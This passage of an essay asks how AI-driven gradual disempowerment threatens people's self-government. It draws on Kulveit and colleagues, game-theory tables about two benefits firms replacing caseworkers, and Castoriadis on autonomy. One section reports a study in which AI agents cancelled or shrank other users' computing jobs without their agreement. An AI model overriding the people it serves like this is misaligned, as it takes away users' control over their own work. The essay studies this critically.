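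By the notes' own account, only "a small fraction of" humans would own the capital, so most people could not live on it. Suppose the caseworker has €30,000 in savings. At a return of 5%, she would earn €1,500 a year. Even if an AI boom raised the return to 30%, she would earn only €9,000. She would need public payments to live on, and whoever set them would have power over her. Today's pensioners also live on state payments, but they have votes that politicians want and live among workers whom the state needs.

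The notes also argue that concentrated power is more likely than universal disempowerment. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the most powerful governments. If AI systems did what these leaders wanted and gave them truthful information, the leaders would foresee the danger and could agree to avoid competition that would leave them powerless. The notes give a rough guess that, if developers solve alignment, universal disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

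That is only a guess, but the point about leaders is persuasive. Still, the caseworker has little reason to feel reassured, because the same notes accept that states will have less incentive to serve citizens whose work has no economic value. They also accept that markets could take influence away from most people without anybody planning it. By Pettit's test, the caseworker is unfree if a few dozen executives and officials can interfere with her at will, just as she would be if an AI system could.

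Another suggestion in the notes is that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Doing so might well improve people's lives. But the slave in Pettit's example also lives well under a kindly master, without governing himself. People would govern themselves under this arrangement only if they had chosen it knowingly and could take the decisions back.

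A historian might object that institutions were never as well aligned with people's interests as the argument assumes. Kulveit and colleagues partly concede this. They don't claim that institutions are just or satisfy everyone, only that AI threatens the mechanisms that keep them somewhat in line. Slavery is a harder problem for them, because plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved people's work and still gave them no say. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need. Work has therefore protected people less than the argument implies, but a narrower version still holds, because people can't bargain by withholding work that nobody wants. Those whom institutions serve badly today have less to lose, but they have no reason to expect more say once their work is worth nothing.

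### Two firms and a shared rule

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that give AI more control. To see whether one firm could keep that oversight if its rival didn't, suppose governments pay two companies, North and South, to process benefit claims. Each can keep caseworkers who judge every refusal, or drop them and let the software decide. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of euros, with North's first.

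| | South keeps its caseworkers | South drops them |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps its caseworkers | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| North drops them | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

If only one company drops its caseworkers, it becomes faster and cheaper and takes most of the contracts. If both do, neither gains an advantage, prices fall, and both have to compensate applicants for wrongful refusals.

North earns more by dropping its caseworkers whatever South does: €9 million a year instead of €6 million if South keeps its own, and €4 million instead of €1 million if South doesn't. South is in the same position. So both drop their caseworkers and earn €4 million each, although each would have earned €6 million if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if North's director sincerely wanted caseworkers to use their own judgement and wrote them an excellent role specification, keeping to it would cost North €3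 million a year if South had dropped its caseworkers.

Now suppose a law fines any company €5 million a year for refusing claims without a human judge:

| | South keeps its caseworkers | South drops them |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps its caseworkers | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| North drops them | 4, 1 | −1, −1 |

Keeping the caseworkers now pays better whatever the other company does, so both keep them, even if neither director cares about anyone's autonomy.

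The law has to be enforceable. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the expected penalty from a €5 million fine would be €2.5 million, less than the €3 million a company gains by dropping its caseworkers. The fine would have to exceed €6 million to outweigh that gain. It would also have to rise as the software improved, because Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost by following a rule, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

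The law also wouldn't bind a third company in a country without such a law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence, and they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. International rules are possible but slow. Even within the EU, only four countries met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. Testing would make AI safer to use, but it wouldn't remove a company's incentive to replace its caseworkers.

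Companies that compete year after year might keep their caseworkers without a law, because each can threaten to drop its own for good as soon as the other does. A company that breaks this arrangement gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. With these figures, it does better to keep its caseworkers if it values profit next year at least 60% as much as the same profit this year. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts this kind of cooperation from the leaders of AI companies and states. The cooperation is harder to sustain among twenty companies than between two, and it fails if one company thinks it can put the other out of business. An explicit agreement might also break competition law.

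In some markets the dilemma doesn't arise, because keeping people is profitable. For example, if governments awarded contracts according to how many decisions were upheld on appeal, and caseworkers caught errors that the software missed, contractors would profit from keeping the caseworkers. That advantage would disappear if the software came to judge claims better alone than with their help.

The table also applies to two caseworkers competing for one job. One insists on a limit of 37 files a day and the other accepts 60. A person acting alone can specify her role only if she can afford to lose the job to somebody who doesn't.

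### When everyone has their own agent

Both Kulveit and colleagues and their critic suggest giving people AI representatives to stand up for their interests. If everyone had a loyal agent, perhaps nobody would need a shared rule. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everybody, using 77 simulated scenarios in four settings.

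In one setting, between 4 and 16 users shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Larger groups also had more idle agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

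In another setting, users placed a group food order or booked a trip together, and one of them had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. When a team completed an order, the request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order (94–99% of the time), but that agent had the message in front of it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. A user could therefore state her wishes clearly and have an agent pass them on without affecting the result.

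The computing scores measured the total value of the work, not how much say each user had, so they don't by themselves justify putting one agent in charge of everyone. With OpenAI's and Qwen's models, agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group can do better overall by overriding some of its members, and a single coordinator would have the power to override any of them.

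Rules closed much of the gap while each user kept an agent. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. With Opus 5, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. For group orders, they blocked the purchase until the agent placing it had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of the runs that had failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without changes. Letting only a lead agent check out raised this to just 47%, although lead agents had helped with the computing budget.

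The users in these scenarios were simulated, and the researchers chose the rules. A real clinic that gives an urgent patient somebody else's appointment has to decide who should wait, and the patients have an interest in how it decides.

Separate agents can also fail because they reason too similarly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave AI agents a shared traffic forecast. The agents crowded onto one road, and their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, though any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. All-human groups stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. If those agents had been choosing routes for users, the users would have done better to choose for themselves.

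### Rules that people know they made

If people need shared rules, their self-government depends partly on who makes those rules. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis (1922–1997) held that every society creates its own laws and customs, but that most societies attribute them to something else, such as God, their ancestors or historical necessity. He called these societies heteronomous, meaning that they live under what they take to be another's law. *Confronting Heteronomy* stresses that societies create heteronomy for themselves too. An autonomous society knows that it makes its own rules, so it can question and change them.

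"The market leaves us no choice" is a modern example of heteronomy. If North's director says this about dropping the caseworkers, it may be true of the company, which would lose €3 million a year by keeping them. But society still has a choice, because its legislators decide how governments award contracts and could introduce the fine.

Castoriadis also asked how a person can govern herself under laws she didn't write. In an extract published by Chto Delat, he answers that she can if she is able to say, on reflection, that "this law is also mine". She can say this even of a law she doesn't approve of, as long as she had a real possibility of taking part in making it and carrying it out. A caseworker who argued for a quota of 30 files and lost to colleagues who preferred 37 could still call the quota hers, but not if her managers had fixed the number before the meeting.

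The working standard of autonomy is whether a worker can judge, act on her own values and refuse within her role. Castoriadis would also ask whether she has a part in the decisions that determine whether the role exists. Telos Press quotes his view that, since no society can do without power, liberty has to begin with everyone's equal participation in power.

He had earlier applied this idea to the workplace. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cornelius Castoriadis* describes a 1955 essay in which he divided society into people who direct and people who carry out orders, and complained that the directors often knew little about the work. He wanted workers' councils that would express the workers' decisions and bring them the information they needed to make further decisions. He also objected to Marx's treatment of workers as cogs, because workers' unplanned actions could save or ruin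 a badly managed company.

Workers can pressure an institution by stopping work only while it depends on them. A council of caseworkers could bring a benefits office to a halt today, but not once software can process cases without them. They would then need influence as citizens, which they are more likely to secure while their work is still needed. This is a reason to doubt the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that much of the problem can be left until it develops, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. Waiting makes sense if people keep the ability to respond, but under gradual disempowerment most of them would slowly lose it.

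Voting together also has limits. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would be enough, because AI could influence what voters want. A majority could also vote to remove the caseworker's protection against dismissal, so she would still need personal safeguards. Castoriadis accepted that democracy has no firm guarantees. He put most trust in educating people to accept the need for laws and be able to question them. He also thought autonomy always involves self-limitation. A community that forbids software from refusing claims on its own, knowing that this costs more, is limiting itself in his sense.

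### Whose agency the European advisers would protect

*The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement issued by the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers on 16 November 2026, warns that society is becoming dependent on AI and that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. The advisers want the EU to enforce its existing laws and resist pressure to weaken them. They would let low-risk uses of AI advance faster, but require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

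An office that replaces one caseworker with software can hire another next month, but if every office dismisses its caseworkers and nobody trains for the job for ten years, the change will be very hard to undo. A government that followed the advice on reversibility could therefore demand much stronger evidence before abolishing an occupation than before introducing software alongside it.

The advisers also call for protecting "human agency". DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whether this means the agency of the system's operator, its overseer or the person it affects. In its example, a housing clerk may change any place in a ranking of 200 applicants but has forty minutes to check it, or twelve seconds per name. The applicants have no way to tell her what the ranking has missed. More time would help the clerk but might do little for the applicants.

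The caseworker's interests can conflict with those of her applicants too. If the software really did judge claims better than she does, keeping her at her desk for her own sake would harm the people she is there to serve. Autonomy doesn't entitle her to keep the same job for ever. It does give her, and the applicants, a claim to take part in deciding what replaces it. A tenth clause of her role specification could say so, provided that the legislature gave it the force of law:

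10. Software may not refuse a claim without a human judge unless the legislature permits it after hearing from staff and applicants. If it does, applicants may still appeal to a person, and the office must keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

A later legislature could repeal this clause. Repeal would be harder if applicants were organised and voted, and if the office had kept enough trained caseworkers to show that the alternative still worked.
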